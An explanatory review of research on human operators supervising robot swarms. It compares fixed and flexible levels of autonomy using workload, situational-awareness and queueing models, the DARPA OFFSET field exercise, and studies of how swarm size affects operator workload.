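# Fixed and flexible levels of autonomy in human-swarm teams

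## What does it mean to fix a swarm's level of autonomy?

A robot swarm is a large group of robots whose collective behaviour arises mainly from local interactions, without individual commands to each robot. In most proposed uses, a human operator directs or supervises the swarm. The swarm's level of autonomy is how much it may decide without the operator. A designer can set this level before a mission and leave it unchanged (fixed autonomy) or let it change as the mission and the operator change (flexible autonomy). Much of the literature on human-swarm interaction favours flexible autonomy, on the grounds that fixed autonomy gives operators too much or too little to do, weakens their grasp of events, and leads them to check the swarm carelessly and lose skills.

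*Characterization of Indicators for Adaptive Human-Swarm Teaming* (2022), by Aya Hussein and colleagues, describes a scenario in which a human and a swarm search for survivors after an earthquake. The swarm's ground robots, each with a camera and a laser scanner, look for victims across an urban area and carry them to collection points for first aid. The aim is to retrieve as many people as possible in the time allowed. The operator pilots a drone overhead. Its sensors are better than the robots', so the operator can judge more reliably whether an area holds anyone, but it cannot get into the places that the ground robots can reach. Without the operator's input, the swarm always heads for the nearest victim. The operator can see how the victims are spread out and guess where they will move next, so they can often suggest a better route.

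At a low level of autonomy, the operator makes nearly every decision, including which street to search, which robots to send, whether a blurred camera image shows a person, and when to start a retrieval. The robots do little more than avoid collisions. At a middle level, the robots spread out and approach likely victims on their own but wait for the operator to confirm each find. The operator also redirects part of the swarm when the drone's view shows a better option. At a high level, the swarm searches for, identifies and retrieves victims by its own rules, while the operator watches a map, reads notices of rescues and steps in if something looks wrong.

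Both ends of this range have drawbacks. Close control raises the operator's error rate and adds heavy traffic to the radio network, and network delays can make an instruction outdated before it arrives. A swarm that makes its own decisions may misidentify victims, and it acts on what its robots can sense nearby, which is a biased sample of the disaster.

### A swarm and a team of drones

*Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes swarms from other groups of robots by how the robots coordinate. Each robot in a swarm follows a local control law, a rule that determines its next movement from its own state and its surroundings, including its neighbours. In flocking, the classic example, every robot keeps clear of its neighbours, matches their velocity and tries to stay in the middle of them, which produces a flock although no robot holds a plan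 of it. Other multi-robot systems have explicit goals, make individual and group plans, and can give different robots different roles. If three of the four drones in such a team crashed, the fourth could still search its quarter of the map, whereas a single swarm robot could probably do very little.

The operator's effort differs too. Kolling and colleagues describe it with a notation from computer science, in which O(n) means that the work grows in proportion to n. An operator who attends to n independent drones in turn has O(n) work. An operator who draws a search area on a map and leaves the robots to share it out has O(1) work, because this takes one action whether there are ten robots or a thousand. In the worst case, effort grows faster than the number of robots because the robots depend on each other but cannot coordinate by themselves, as when an operator controls several robots pushing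 one box.

Swarm designers aim for O(1) operator workload, which stays constant as robots are added, but they don't always achieve it. Once an operator splits the swarm into k groups with separate orders, the work grows at least in proportion to k, and faster if the groups interfere with each other. Still, *A review of human swarm interaction* (Barca, 2026) reports that one person has supervised a mixed swarm of 174 ground and air vehicles.

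Neglect also affects a swarm differently from a robot that works alone. A lone robot tends to do worse the longer its operator neglects it. But a swarm often needs time to settle after an order, and a second order that comes too soon can break it into fragments, so some neglect helps, an effect researchers call neglect benevolence. An experiment in which one person commands four drones is therefore not an experiment on swarms, even when it is designed to answer the same question about autonomy.

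### Ability and permission

Hussein and Abbass (2018), in *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction*, distinguish a swarm's level of automation from its level of autonomy, which ordinary usage conflates. The level of automation is how much the swarm can do by itself, regardless of what anyone permits. The level of autonomy is how much it is allowed to decide. If the ground robots can usually tell a person from a heap of clothes, that ability is part of their automation. Whether they may begin a retrieval based on that judgement, or must wait for the operator, is a matter of autonomy.

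A swarm's permission to act on its own can exceed its ability or fall short of it. If permission exceeds ability, the team relies on the swarm for something it does badly, and performance drops. For example, robots spend their time on heaps of clothes and pass over people. If permission falls short of ability, robots that could have identified the victims wait for a busy person to look at their pictures. Hussein and Abbass describe the first case as over-reliance and the second as underuse. They add that the operator's trust also limits how much autonomy is useful, since an operator may reject the automation altogether if it has more autonomy than they trust it with.

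Ability is hard to measure in a swarm. Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming*, propose to estimate it from the robots' need for help, which they term human dependence. They look at how performance falls while the operator neglects a robot and how it recovers once the operator returns. Performance P then takes one of two forms:

- P = P_I(π, C, t_on, T_N) while the operator is interacting with the robot
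- P = P_N(π, C, t_off) while the operator is neglecting it

Here π is the level of autonomy and C is the complexity of the situation. t_on is the time since the current interaction began, t_off is the time since the current period of neglect began, and T_N is how long the robot was neglected before the current interaction. A capable robot loses little from neglect and also gains little from attention. Because C appears in both lines, the same robots with the same π may need almost no help in open streets but a lot in a collapsed car park.

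### Scales of autonomy, fixed and flexible

The best-known scale of autonomy, by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, runs from 1, where the human controls everything, to 10, where the machine has full autonomy. Kolling and colleagues follow common usage and call its steps levels of automation, although the scale measures how much the machine is permitted to do. They place human-swarm systems at 7 or above.

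A swarm can rate high on the ten-point scale while its operator still makes most of the decisions that matter to the mission. Much of the autonomy in a swarm serves only to coordinate the robots, which set their own spacing and headings because nobody could do it for them. The operator may still choose the area to search and declare a find.

A four-step scale by Mi and Yang (2013) fits swarms more closely, and Hussein and Abbass adopt it, as does Barca. In manual operation, the human makes all the decisions and performs the swarm's actions. In human-oriented semi-autonomy, the swarm often relies on human instructions. In machine-oriented semi-autonomy, it mostly runs itself and informs the operator of important events. In full autonomy, it needs no human intervention. The low, middle and high settings of the earthquake search correspond roughly to the first three steps.

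Any such scale reduces several choices to one number. The taxonomy in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* splits control work into four functions: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. A designer can give each function to the human, the computer or both. Two earthquake teams might therefore both count as "middle" even though in one the software proposes routes and the operator picks, while in the other the operator proposes routes and the software carries them out. But one number is enough for the swarm that Hussein and colleagues describe, which patrols a set of checkpoints while the operator steers some of the robots directly. Its level of autonomy depends only on how many robots the operator is steering.

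Fixing a swarm's level of autonomy means choosing it before the mission and keeping it the same until the end. The robots still react to obstacles and to each other, and the operator can still give any orders that level allows. For example, the operator might order a scattered swarm to regroup, but could not start letting it decide for itself when to regroup, because that would change its level of autonomy.

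Autonomy is flexible if its level can change during the mission. The usual classification of flexible autonomy, from a 2014 review by Jessie Chen and Michael Barnes, is based on who changes the level.

- In adjustable autonomy the operator does it. An operator with forty unconfirmed sightings on the screen might hand the job of confirming them to the swarm and take it back later. Hussein and Abbass, like Barca, use the word "adaptable" for this.
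- In adaptive autonomy software does it, in response to a signal called a trigger. The trigger might be a sign that the operator is tiring, or a fall in the rate of rescues.
- In mixed-initiative autonomy both can do it. Software might step in only when time is very short and otherwise leave the choice to the operator, or it might act first and let the operator overrule it.

### Workload, awareness, complacency and skill

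The case against fixed autonomy rests on what happens to the operator, and it uses four terms from the study of human factors.

Workload is the demand a task makes on the operator's limited attention and effort. The operator's performance suffers when workload is too high (overload) or too low (underload). The standard measure is NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. Right after a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, their effort and frustration, and how well they think they did. Researchers then combine the ratings into a score. The questionnaire works well enough for comparing two conditions after an experiment, but software cannot use it during a mission to detect that the operator is struggling, as Hussein and colleagues point out. Like any self-report, it also depends on memory, personality and how each person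 reads the questions.

Mica Endsley defines situational awareness as perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Each part builds on the one before, so someone can manage the first and fail at the other two. In the earthquake search, an operator might notice that six robots have stopped (perception), realise that rubble has cut them off (understanding), and foresee that the victims on the far side will not be reached for the next half hour (anticipation).

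To measure awareness, researchers often use Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). At random moments during a simulated mission, the experimenter freezes the simulation, blanks the displays and asks the participant about all three parts of awareness, for example where the robots are, which group is in difficulty and which will run out of battery first. The experimenter marks the answers against the true state of the simulation. SAGAT thus tests what people know, whereas a questionnaire would only record how aware they felt. It works only in simulation, because nobody can freeze a real rescue, and nobody has a record of its true state to mark the answers against.

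Complacency means checking an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants. An operator who rarely checks a nearly faultless swarm may be using their attention sensibly, but checking just as rarely would be complacent if the swarm missed one victim in five.

Skill degradation is the loss of the ability to do a task by hand after automation has done it for a long time. An operator who has not steered robots through rubble for a year may barely be able to take over when the swarm fails.

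### The claim and its sources

Hussein and colleagues argued in 2018 that fixing the level of autonomy produces "a rigid system with little smartness", and that the human has to fill the gap between what the task requires and what the fixed design supplies. A low level overloads the operator, who has to do most of the work, while a high level could leave the operator underloaded. Both conditions can make situational awareness hard to sustain and can lower engagement and performance, both for the operator and for the whole system. They also link fixed autonomy to complacency and skill degradation, and give the example of a person with several tasks who fails to notice that the automation has failed.

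They warn that adjustable autonomy, like fixed autonomy, can lead to complacency, because if the swarm performs well from the start, the operator who controls its autonomy is unlikely to notice when it stops doing so.

Four years later, *Characterization of Indicators for Adaptive Human-Swarm Teaming* makes almost the same argument about workload. Awareness, engagement and human performance still suffer at both extremes, with skill degradation as a long-term effect. The passage no longer mentions complacency or the drop in system-level performance.

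Other authors have repeated the claim. Hussein and Abbass cite the 2018 survey when they name complacency and long-term skill degradation as consequences of a fixed level. Barca, in the most recent restatement, cites the same survey for the rigidity of fixed autonomy and repeats the points about overload, underload, awareness, complacency and performance, but omits skill degradation. Barca also cites one swarm study, by Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall (2019), on the harm from too much or too little human influence. But the references mostly lead back to the 2018 paragraph, which relies on three older works, none of them a swarm experiment.

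*Situation Awareness Information Dominance & Information Warfare* (Endsley and Jones, 1997), a conceptual study for the United States Air Force about how military crews understand a battle, relates workload to awareness. At very high workload, awareness declines because people can attend to only part of the information or put it together wrongly. Endsley and Jones describe a looser relation at low to moderate workload, where a crew member may know a great deal without working hard, thanks to a well-designed system, or may know little and not be trying to find out more.

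Endsley and Jones say that good awareness makes good performance more likely but does not guarantee it. In a study of air combat that they cite, awareness was related to performance only among pilots with the technical and operational capability to use what they knew, and pilots who realised that their awareness was poor could sometimes change their behaviour and avoid the worst outcomes. Endsley and Jones also say that pilots who work with automation become worse at detecting system errors and taking over by hand, and attribute this partly to lost manual skill and partly to lost awareness.

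On complacency, Hussein and colleagues cite a 1993 paper by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh in *The International Journal of Aviation Psychology*, in which people doing several tasks were less likely to notice automation failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant. On skill degradation, they cite "Dynamic decision aiding: the impact of adaptive automation on mental workload", a chapter by Brian Hilburn, who worked on air traffic control.

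## How can one fixed level both overload and under-load the operator?

A level of autonomy determines which decisions the swarm must bring to the operator, but not how often they come up. At the middle level in the earthquake search, the robots send the operator a picture of every likely victim for confirmation. The operator may get one picture every few minutes while the robots cross an empty car park. When they reach a collapsed block of flats, pictures may arrive faster than anyone can look at them.

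The value of human help also varies with the terrain. Sycara and Lewis, in *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, describe an experiment in which 32 people helped a simulated swarm collect information that appeared at random places. In open surroundings, people who switched the swarm between general-purpose behaviours did worse than an algorithm written for the task. Among walls, hallways and obstacles, people who could select groups of robots and command them did better than the algorithm. A level of autonomy that suits open ground may therefore work badly in hallways, even with the same swarm and operator.

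### The operator as a queue

Researchers who study one person in charge of several drones or ground vehicles often model the operator as the single server in a queue, like the only clerk at a counter. Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, justify the model by noting that people can solve only one complex problem at a time. They can switch quickly between problems, but the problems still line up. The share of time that the operator is busy, which this literature calls utilization, is then

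busy share = requests per minute × minutes per request

Suppose, for illustration, that each request takes the operator 15 seconds, and that the robots meet situations needing a decision twice a minute in a quiet phase and ten times a minute in a surge. The table shows the share of time the operator is busy under two fixed levels of autonomy and one flexible arrangement.

| Requests that reach the operator | Quiet phase | Surge |
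|---|---|---|
| All of them | 50% | 250% |
| One in four | 12.5% | 62.5% |
| All when quiet, one in four in a surge | 50% | 62.5% |

At a busy share of 250%, requests pile up. An operator who works without a pause handles four a minute, so in a ten-minute surge they would handle 40 of 100 requests and leave 60 waiting. Because new requests keep coming in the quiet phase that follows, clearing the backlog would take another half hour.

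Waits become a problem well before the busy share reaches 100%. If requests arrive at random and handling times follow an exponential distribution, the average wait before the operator starts on a request is the average handling time multiplied by ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the busy share. If requests take 15 seconds on average, the average wait is 15 seconds at a busy share of 50%, 35 seconds at 70% and more than two minutes at 90%.

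If the swarm settles three out of four requests by itself, the operator is no longer overloaded but has only seven or eight seconds of work per minute in the quiet phase. A flexible level avoids both problems if someone or something changes it at the right moment.

### How much variation one level can absorb

The same model gives a general condition, which is also only an illustration. Let L and H be the lowest and highest busy shares at which the operator still performs well. Let D_min and D_max be the busy shares that the quietest and busiest phases would produce if every request reached the operator, and let p be the constant share of requests that a fixed level passes on. The operator stays within the limits if

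- p × D_min ≥ L
- p × D_max ≤ H

A fixed level can avoid both overload and under-load only if D_max / D_min ≤ H / L, where D_max and D_min are the demand in the busiest and quietest phases, and H and L are the operator's upper and lower workload limits.

In the worked example, demand varies by a factor of five. If H is 70% and L is 20%, H/L is only 3.5, so no constant share of requests keeps the operator within both limits. Passing on 40% of requests keeps the operator 20% busy in the quiet phase but fully occupied in the surge. Passing on 28% lowers the surge figure to 70%, but the quiet phase then falls to 14%. If L is 10% instead, any share between 20% and 28% works, including the one in four from the table. With H at 70%, the example therefore supports flexible autonomy only if operators start to suffer from underload at a busy share above 14%.

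Hussein and colleagues wrote that a fixed design causes trouble whatever level the designer chooses. On this model, that claim is too strong, because a mission can run at one level throughout if demand varies only mildly. Flexibility also cannot prevent every case of underload. If a quiet phase produces less work than L, the operator will be underloaded even when handling every request.

A real level of autonomy passes a kind of decision to the operator, not a fixed percentage of requests, so the model's constant share is a simplification. If the robots must refer every doubtful picture, rubble will probably increase both the number of pictures and the proportion that are doubtful, making the surge worse than the model predicts. Levels also come in steps, so a designer who needs to pass on between 20% and 28% of requests may find that one level passes on half of them and the next passes on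 a tenth.

### Where the limits lie

The usual upper limit on how much of the time an operator should be busy is 70%. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed significantly worse above that level. *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization* (Lee, Kolling and Lewis, 2011) traces the figure to air traffic control simulations that Schmidt published in 1978, where delays rose rapidly as the share of time spent busy went from 65% to 75%. Cummings and Guerlain found a similar limit in 2007 among people redirecting cruise missiles, and a 2010 study found it again among people who controlled several drones with the help of planning software. The agreement across three such different tasks is encouraging, but none of them involved a swarm, and Schmidt measured delays, which rise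 steeply in that range in almost any queue.

An experiment by Lee and colleagues found no threshold. Their 28 participants, who had no experience of air traffic control, set the speeds of simulated aircraft to keep them from colliding. Breaks of about 8 to 30 seconds alternated with longer stretches of work, so the busy share, counted from the start of the last break, climbed to about 90% by the end of each stretch. The chance of an error rose in a straight line, from roughly 28% at a busy share of one third to 36% at the highest share, with no jump near 70%. A higher busy share also meant more time since the last break, so fatigue may explain some of the rise.

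Lee and colleagues also ask over what period the 70% should apply. Over twenty minutes, fourteen minutes of work and a six-minute break make 70%, as do two rounds of seven minutes' work and three minutes' rest. In their data, errors did not build up from one stretch of work to the next. If that is also true of swarm operators, what matters is how busy they are over a few minutes, and their average workload over a whole mission could be comfortable even if a surge overwhelmed them.

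There is much less evidence for a lower limit on workload. Hart (2010), in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, noted that researchers had reported steep drops in performance only at high workload, although textbooks often draw performance against workload as a symmetrical hump. In Hart's experiment, 30 people supervised a small network of highly autonomous vehicles on a long mission to find, track and destroy targets. The software prompted them to revise the plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on their group. On average, the mission required them to be busy for 1.87% of the time, not counting monitoring, but they were busy for 11.4% because they revised plans more often than they had to and created extra search tasks. Total busy time was about the same in all three groups.

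Busier participants found and destroyed targets faster, but their vehicles tracked targets less well because the extra commands interrupted the tracking software, which worked better when left alone. Hart concluded that low workload did not necessarily harm performance. If a busy share of 11.4% is enough, then the operator in the worked example, at 12.5% in the quiet phase, is not underloaded, and one fixed level is sufficient. But Hart's participants settled at 11.4% on their own, and they spent 44% of the mission distracted, mostly by things like phones, email and homework. The 11.4% figure therefore shows how busy people keep themselves when they have little to do, which may be less than they need to perform well.

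A more recent experiment, *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), found problems with both overload and underload. In it, 24 people watched between three and nine simulated automated vehicles driving around a suburb modelled on Coventry. Their only task was to flag vehicles that might need help from a separate remote operator. They monitored best with five to seven vehicles and coped with brief surges to nine. With only three, they tended to micromanage and called for interventions the vehicles did not need. If a supervisor's load is proportional to the number of vehicles, the best range has an H/L of only 1.4, and a fixed level could not keep the operator within it through even modest swings in demand. The brief surges to nine suggest that the range is wider for short periods. The vehicles also drove independently, unlike swarm robots.

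### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

The request rate in the queue model has to come from somewhere, and for independent robots there is a standard way to estimate it. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can do without the operator before its performance falls below an acceptable threshold. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to bring it back above the threshold. While one robot works unattended, the operator can attend to others, so the number of robots that one person can control, known as the fan-out, is

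fan-out = NT / IT + 1

Each robot occupies the operator for its interaction time (IT) in every cycle of neglect time plus interaction time (NT + IT), so the fan-out is the number of robots that keeps the operator busy 100% of the time.

The worked example could describe five robots that can each work alone for 135 seconds and then need 15 seconds of attention. Together they send two requests a minute, and the fan-out is ten. If rubble cuts the time each can work alone to 15 seconds, they send ten requests a minute as long as the operator answers promptly, and the fan-out falls to two. The operator now has three robots too many, although the robots' level of autonomy hasn't changed.

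The operator cannot answer that promptly, and a robot that is waiting for help does not send further requests. With five robots, the backlog can never exceed five, so overload leaves robots idle. Sycara and Lewis regard this closed queue as more realistic than one in which requests arrive regardless of how quickly the operator works.

More autonomy generally means a longer neglect time and a higher fan-out. *Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams* (Goodrich, Sujit and colleagues, 2011) cites an overview in which existing systems ranged from three or more people per Predator drone to ten or twelve Tomahawk missiles per person. Fan-out jumped when systems moved from management by consent, where the machines wait for a person's approval, to management by exception, where they act unless a person vetoes the action.

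The formula is optimistic, however. As Nehme and Cummings point out, it leaves no room for queues, and it takes for granted that the operator is never idle while a vehicle needs attention and always turns to the right one. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add the time that vehicles spend waiting (WT) to the interaction time:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

They estimated these waits with 12 people, mostly military personnel or officer cadets, who each supervised four simulated drones on a bombing mission with one of four scheduling aids. Including the waits cut the predicted fan-out by between 36% and 67%, depending on the aid. Delays in noticing that a drone needed help contributed more than queues did, averaging 264 seconds compared with 35. The smallest cut, 36%, was for the most autonomous version, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator objected within 30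 seconds. Only three people used each aid, so the ranking of the aids is weak evidence, but with every aid the original formula overestimated how many drones a person could manage.

Waits caused by poor attention also get longer as the operator gets busier. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings found this pattern in an experiment with 74 participants, reported in *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*. A surge would then both lengthen the queue and make the operator slower to notice what is in it.

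However, operators can even out part of the variation in workload that a fixed level exposes them to. Sycara and Lewis suggest that a person may spend longer on each robot in a slack period, raising its performance well above the threshold, and then neglect it for longer than usual when things get busy. This fits studies of human operators in which performance per robot fell smoothly as the team grew and did not collapse at the fan-out limit.

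### Why swarms strain the formula

Fan-out is the number of robots an operator can manage by attending to them one at a time. A swarm operator more often addresses a group, so Hussein and colleagues multiply the interaction time by f(N), a function of the number of robots the operator is dealing with. For independent robots, f(N) = N, which gives the ordinary fan-out. With O(1) control, f(N) stays at 1, and the formula sets no limit on swarm size. If the robots interfere with each other so that f(N) = N², an operator who could manage ten independent robots could manage only three.

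The way an operator's effort grows with swarm size can change during a single mission. An operator may direct two hundred robots with one command until the swarm breaks up around an obstacle, and then have to steer the stragglers back one at a time. Quiet phases take the same effort in a large swarm as in a small one, but the effort of recovering stragglers grows with the number of robots. D_max / D_min therefore rises with swarm size, and a fixed level becomes harder to justify. The argument does not apply to a swarm that rarely needs individual attention, and Hussein and colleagues cite two foraging experiments in which the operator's instructions or workload hardly changed with swarm size.

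The fan-out model also doesn't account for neglect benevolence, because in the model performance falls as soon as the operator looks away. In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) had 21 people guide 40 simulated robots around an open field to find 40 targets. When the operator ordered a new heading, each robot received it with a random error, then repeatedly averaged its heading with those of its neighbours until they agreed. Each further order reintroduced the errors. A target counted as found only when six robots detected it at once, so a scattered swarm could miss targets it passed over.

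In one condition, orders took ten seconds to reach the robots and the picture on the screen was ten seconds old. Participants gave fewer orders than without the delay (about 18 on average against 28), and the swarm stayed better connected (0.111 against 0.084 on a standard measure of network connectivity). But participants also found fewer targets (16.71 against 19.86). When the display also predicted where the robots would be once an order took effect, participants still gave only about 19 orders and the swarm stayed well connected, but they found 18.86 targets, which was not significantly different from the result without the delay. Walker and colleagues took the results as considerable support for neglect benevolence. The results show that leaving the swarm alone for longer kept it connected, and that operators with the predictive display could give a third fewer orders without finding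 significantly fewer targets, but not that waiting improved the search.

*Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (Sycara, 2016) defines neglect benevolence as the existence of states in which giving a command immediately makes performance worse. Sycara and colleagues proved that such states exist in every stable linear time-invariant system, meaning one that settles down by itself and follows linear rules that do not change over time. In a demonstration with robots changing formation, the best time to give the command was after 20.6 seconds, and 10 seconds was too early. In another, an immediate command split the swarm and only four robots reached the goal, whereas all of them reached it after a delayed command. The proof does not directly cover robots that avoid obstacles and lose contact with their neighbours, because they do not follow fixed linear rules. An operator may also be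 unable to tell when a swarm is ready for a command, because a swarm changing formation offers few of the visual cues by which people recognise coordinated movement.

Because of neglect benevolence, some of the delay a surge imposes may do no harm, and an operator who waits for a swarm to settle is doing the job properly, even though they would count as idle in the queue model. But an operator with too little to do may start giving unnecessary commands, as Hart's participants did, and in a swarm each of those commands can undo the agreement the robots have just reached.

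### When one level is enough

The queue model treats every request as urgent. If requests can wait, a short surge need not overload the operator. Suppose the surge lasts one minute and nine quiet minutes follow. If every request goes to the operator, 28 arrive in ten minutes and take seven minutes to handle, so the operator is busy exactly 70% of the time. Six requests are still waiting when the surge ends. The operator clears them within three more minutes, and no request waits much longer than a minute and a half. The same fixed level that failed in a ten-minute surge now works, if that delay is acceptable. The delay may be acceptable for a picture of a heap of clothes, but perhaps not for one of a person trapped by rising water.

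Useful filler tasks prevent under-load. If an operator can review old images in quiet moments and drop them at once when requests arrive, the fixed share has no lower limit, and in the worked example any share up to 28% would work. The filler task must be easy to drop, though. One of Cummings and Mitchell's scheduling aids highlighted future bottlenecks and recommended ways to relieve them. Operators with nothing urgent to do became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and failed to notice drones that needed attention.

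Supervision can also be hard work even when no requests arrive. Participants in the Coventry experiment only watched, and still did worse outside a narrow range. If monitoring takes a constant share m of the operator's time, smaller than L, the condition for a fixed level becomes D_max / D_min ≤ (H − m) / (L − m), which is easier to meet. With H at 70%, L at 20% and m at 10%, demand can vary by a factor of six, and a fixed level that passes on between 20% and 24% of requests would cope with the worked example. If m is at least L, the operator is never underloaded. But monitoring probably gets harder in a surge too, and the operator must still watch the swarm when it makes more of the decisions. If watching alone takes 70% of the operator's time at the peak, the operator will be at the limit even if the swarm handles every request.

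## What happens to swarm operators who have too much or too little to do?

The queue model estimates when an operator will run out of time, but not how overload affects someone operating a real swarm. Few people have measured that effect. The most detailed data come from a military field exercise in November 2021, which Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) describe in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* They answer yes, although their commanders became overloaded in eight of the twelve shifts that produced data.

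### One commander and a hundred robots

The exercise was the last of six in OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In a mock town on an army base, drones and wheeled robots had to gather clues, then find and secure a high-value target. Printed tags around the town stood for clues, civilians, enemies and bombs. Some tags could disable a robot over Bluetooth until a "medic" revived it.

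The commander worked in a room with no view of the swarm and saw the town as a model in a virtual reality headset. A typical order was to survey a building. The commander could pick the robots or let a central program, the dispatcher, choose suitable ones nearby. The team wrote a mission plan in advance, and the commander could launch each part of it with a single signal. The robots found their own routes and tried to free themselves when they blocked each other. Because the dispatcher assigned jobs centrally, these robots relied less on local interactions than a swarm in the strict sense, but there were still far more of them than one person could have driven individually.

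Two people took turns as commander. Both had helped develop the system, had worked on the project since 2017 and used the interface three to eight hours a week. The results therefore show what experts can manage, and a newcomer would probably find the job harder.

The commander wore a microphone and a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a meter on the table recorded noise. Every five seconds, an algorithm used these signals to estimate the commander's mental, physical, auditory and speech workload. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the estimate of visual workload came from a model of someone supervising a single drone. The algorithm combined the five parts into a score from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counted as overload and 25 or less as underload. These scores don't measure the percentage of time spent busy, so they aren't directly comparable with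 the 70% limit from the queueing literature.

Of the 12,181 usable scores, 377 (3.1%) were in the overload range. Adams and colleagues report 3.2%, which is the ratio of overload scores to normal ones.

They also write in their abstract that workload crossed the overload threshold "frequently". This is compatible with the percentage, which measures time rather than the number of crossings. At five seconds per score, the commanders were overloaded for about 31 minutes out of 17 hours. If each spell had lasted half a minute, there would have been about sixty. The longest lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. Adams said in Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* that workload crossed the threshold often, "but just for a few minutes at a time".

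Overload was also unevenly distributed, which the overall percentage doesn't show. On 16 November, important visitors came to watch, and the team planned to launch all 91 of its real robots at once and keep as many as possible moving. During the roughly 35-minute visit, 16% of scores were in the overload range, compared with under 5% for the rest of the shift.

Part of that overload came from the commander's decision to intervene. Many robots block each other after a mass launch, and the commander usually waits for the blockages to clear. This time, with visitors watching, the commander issued orders early to get the swarm moving, and workload rose sharply. It peaked a few minutes later, as the commander tried to work out which robots were still stuck and whether returning robots had finished their jobs or been disabled.

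### What overloaded the commanders

Four of the shifts show that workload did not simply rise with the number of robots. For the self-ratings in the table, the commanders scored their workload aloud about every ten minutes, and Adams and colleagues converted the scores to a 100-point scale.

| Shift | Robots available | Mean estimated workload | Scores in overload | Mean self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
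| 11 November, 15:00 | 26 simulated | 51.9 | 9.5% | 22.1 |
| 13 November, 14:30 | 74 real, 20 simulated | 44.4 | 2.2% | 35.2 |
| 16 November, 10:00 | 91 real, 30 simulated | 50.5 | 7.7% | 43.9 |
| 18 November, 13:30 | 140 real, 50 simulated | 42.2 | 0% | 37.5 |

The shift with only 26 robots, all simulated, had the highest estimated workload of the twelve. The shift with the most robots had no overload, but both commanders ran that swarm together, each taking half of the team's area. The sensors covered only one commander, who felt that sharing the job had lowered their workload. The other felt that sharing had raised theirs, because they had to talk more and work out who had caused what near the boundary.

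Having to deal with robots one at a time was a better predictor of overload. One commander reported feeling "red lined" when the dispatcher could not be trusted to choose robots. In one early shift, it had assigned real and simulated drones to the same orders. The commander then had to pick out the simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could send a real drone up near the safety crew. Both commanders said that selecting individual robots added to their workload, whereas one described launching the mission plan as nerve-racking but fairly low workload.

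Technical failures were the other main cause. The longest spell of overload came on 17 November, when the radio network kept failing while the commander was trying to issue orders to 30 simulated robots. One commander described "flying blind" at another point in the exercise, when the positions on the display lagged half a minute or more behind the robots.

When commanders chose robots themselves instead of leaving the choice to the dispatcher, they lowered the swarm's level of autonomy, and an order that had taken one action now took one for each robot. OFFSET therefore supports the claim that a low level of autonomy can overload an operator. It is weaker evidence against fixing the level, because the commanders were free to change it with each order. They were also most likely to lower it when the automation was working poorly, and poor automation would have made their job harder at any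 level.

### How far to trust the readings

The commander gave the lowest rating to the shift with the highest estimated workload, so at least one of the two measures was badly wrong that afternoon. There is reason to doubt the algorithm, because it treated faster heart rate and breathing partly as signs of physical work, and stress raises both. At the start of the visitors' shift, it estimated the commander's physical workload at 61, although the commander was hardly moving. The commander had reported the maximum level of stress 15 minutes earlier, so stress probably accounted for some of the overload estimated that day.

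Equipment failures added more uncertainty. Even in the five shifts with usable noise data, the meter worked only about a fifth of the time, and the researchers filled the gaps with random values around the average. Some shifts, including the one with 26 robots, had no speech recordings, so the researchers used a model's average instead. The algorithm's estimates still rose when commanders prepared orders and fell when they waited, so it is more useful for finding busy moments than for deciding exactly when commanders were too busy.

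The algorithm is even less reliable for detecting underload. No score fell to 25, and the lowest was 28.7, but the algorithm always added an average amount of visual workload, however little there was to see, which made very low scores unlikely. In the shift with two commanders, one spent time waiting for the other to launch the mission plan and "was not actively doing anything", according to Adams and colleagues. The algorithm still gave scores of about 35, well inside the normal range. The lack of underload readings is therefore weak evidence that the commanders were never underloaded.

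Adams and colleagues report that the commanders completed their missions successfully, often in difficult conditions. One commander did not recall any overload severe enough to affect performance. But the analysis does not compare the commanders' performance during overload with their performance at other times, for example by counting missed tags or lost robots. OFFSET therefore shows that experts can get through a few minutes of overload without the mission collapsing, but not how much worse, if at all, they perform during those minutes.

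### When the swarm changes size

Robots break down, run out of battery or join a mission late, so the number an operator has to watch can change suddenly. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026), Hunt, Landowska and colleagues ask whether workload depends only on the current size of the swarm or also on how large it was just before.

Researchers showed online participants a series of seven-second clips in which simulated drones of four colours flocked across a map. A few seconds into each clip, one drone vanished. Participants then named its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7. For each swarm size, the researchers compared clips shown after a larger or smaller swarm with clips shown after one of the same size.

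In the first study, 16 people watched swarms of 4 to 20 drones that grew or shrank by two at a time. After a decrease, they generally rated their workload the same as or higher than when the size had stayed the same. Hunt and colleagues call this workload residue. After an increase, the ratings were generally the same or lower, as if people had eased into the larger swarm. Whether the swarm grew or shrank made little difference to accuracy.

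The second study, with 18 people, used swarms of 8 to 24 drones and changed the number by four or more at a time. Changes of four produced a similar pattern, more clearly for increases than for decreases. With changes of eight or more, the differences in workload faded, but differences in accuracy appeared. People were less accurate after a large increase, and more accurate after a large decrease, than they were with the same number of drones and no change.

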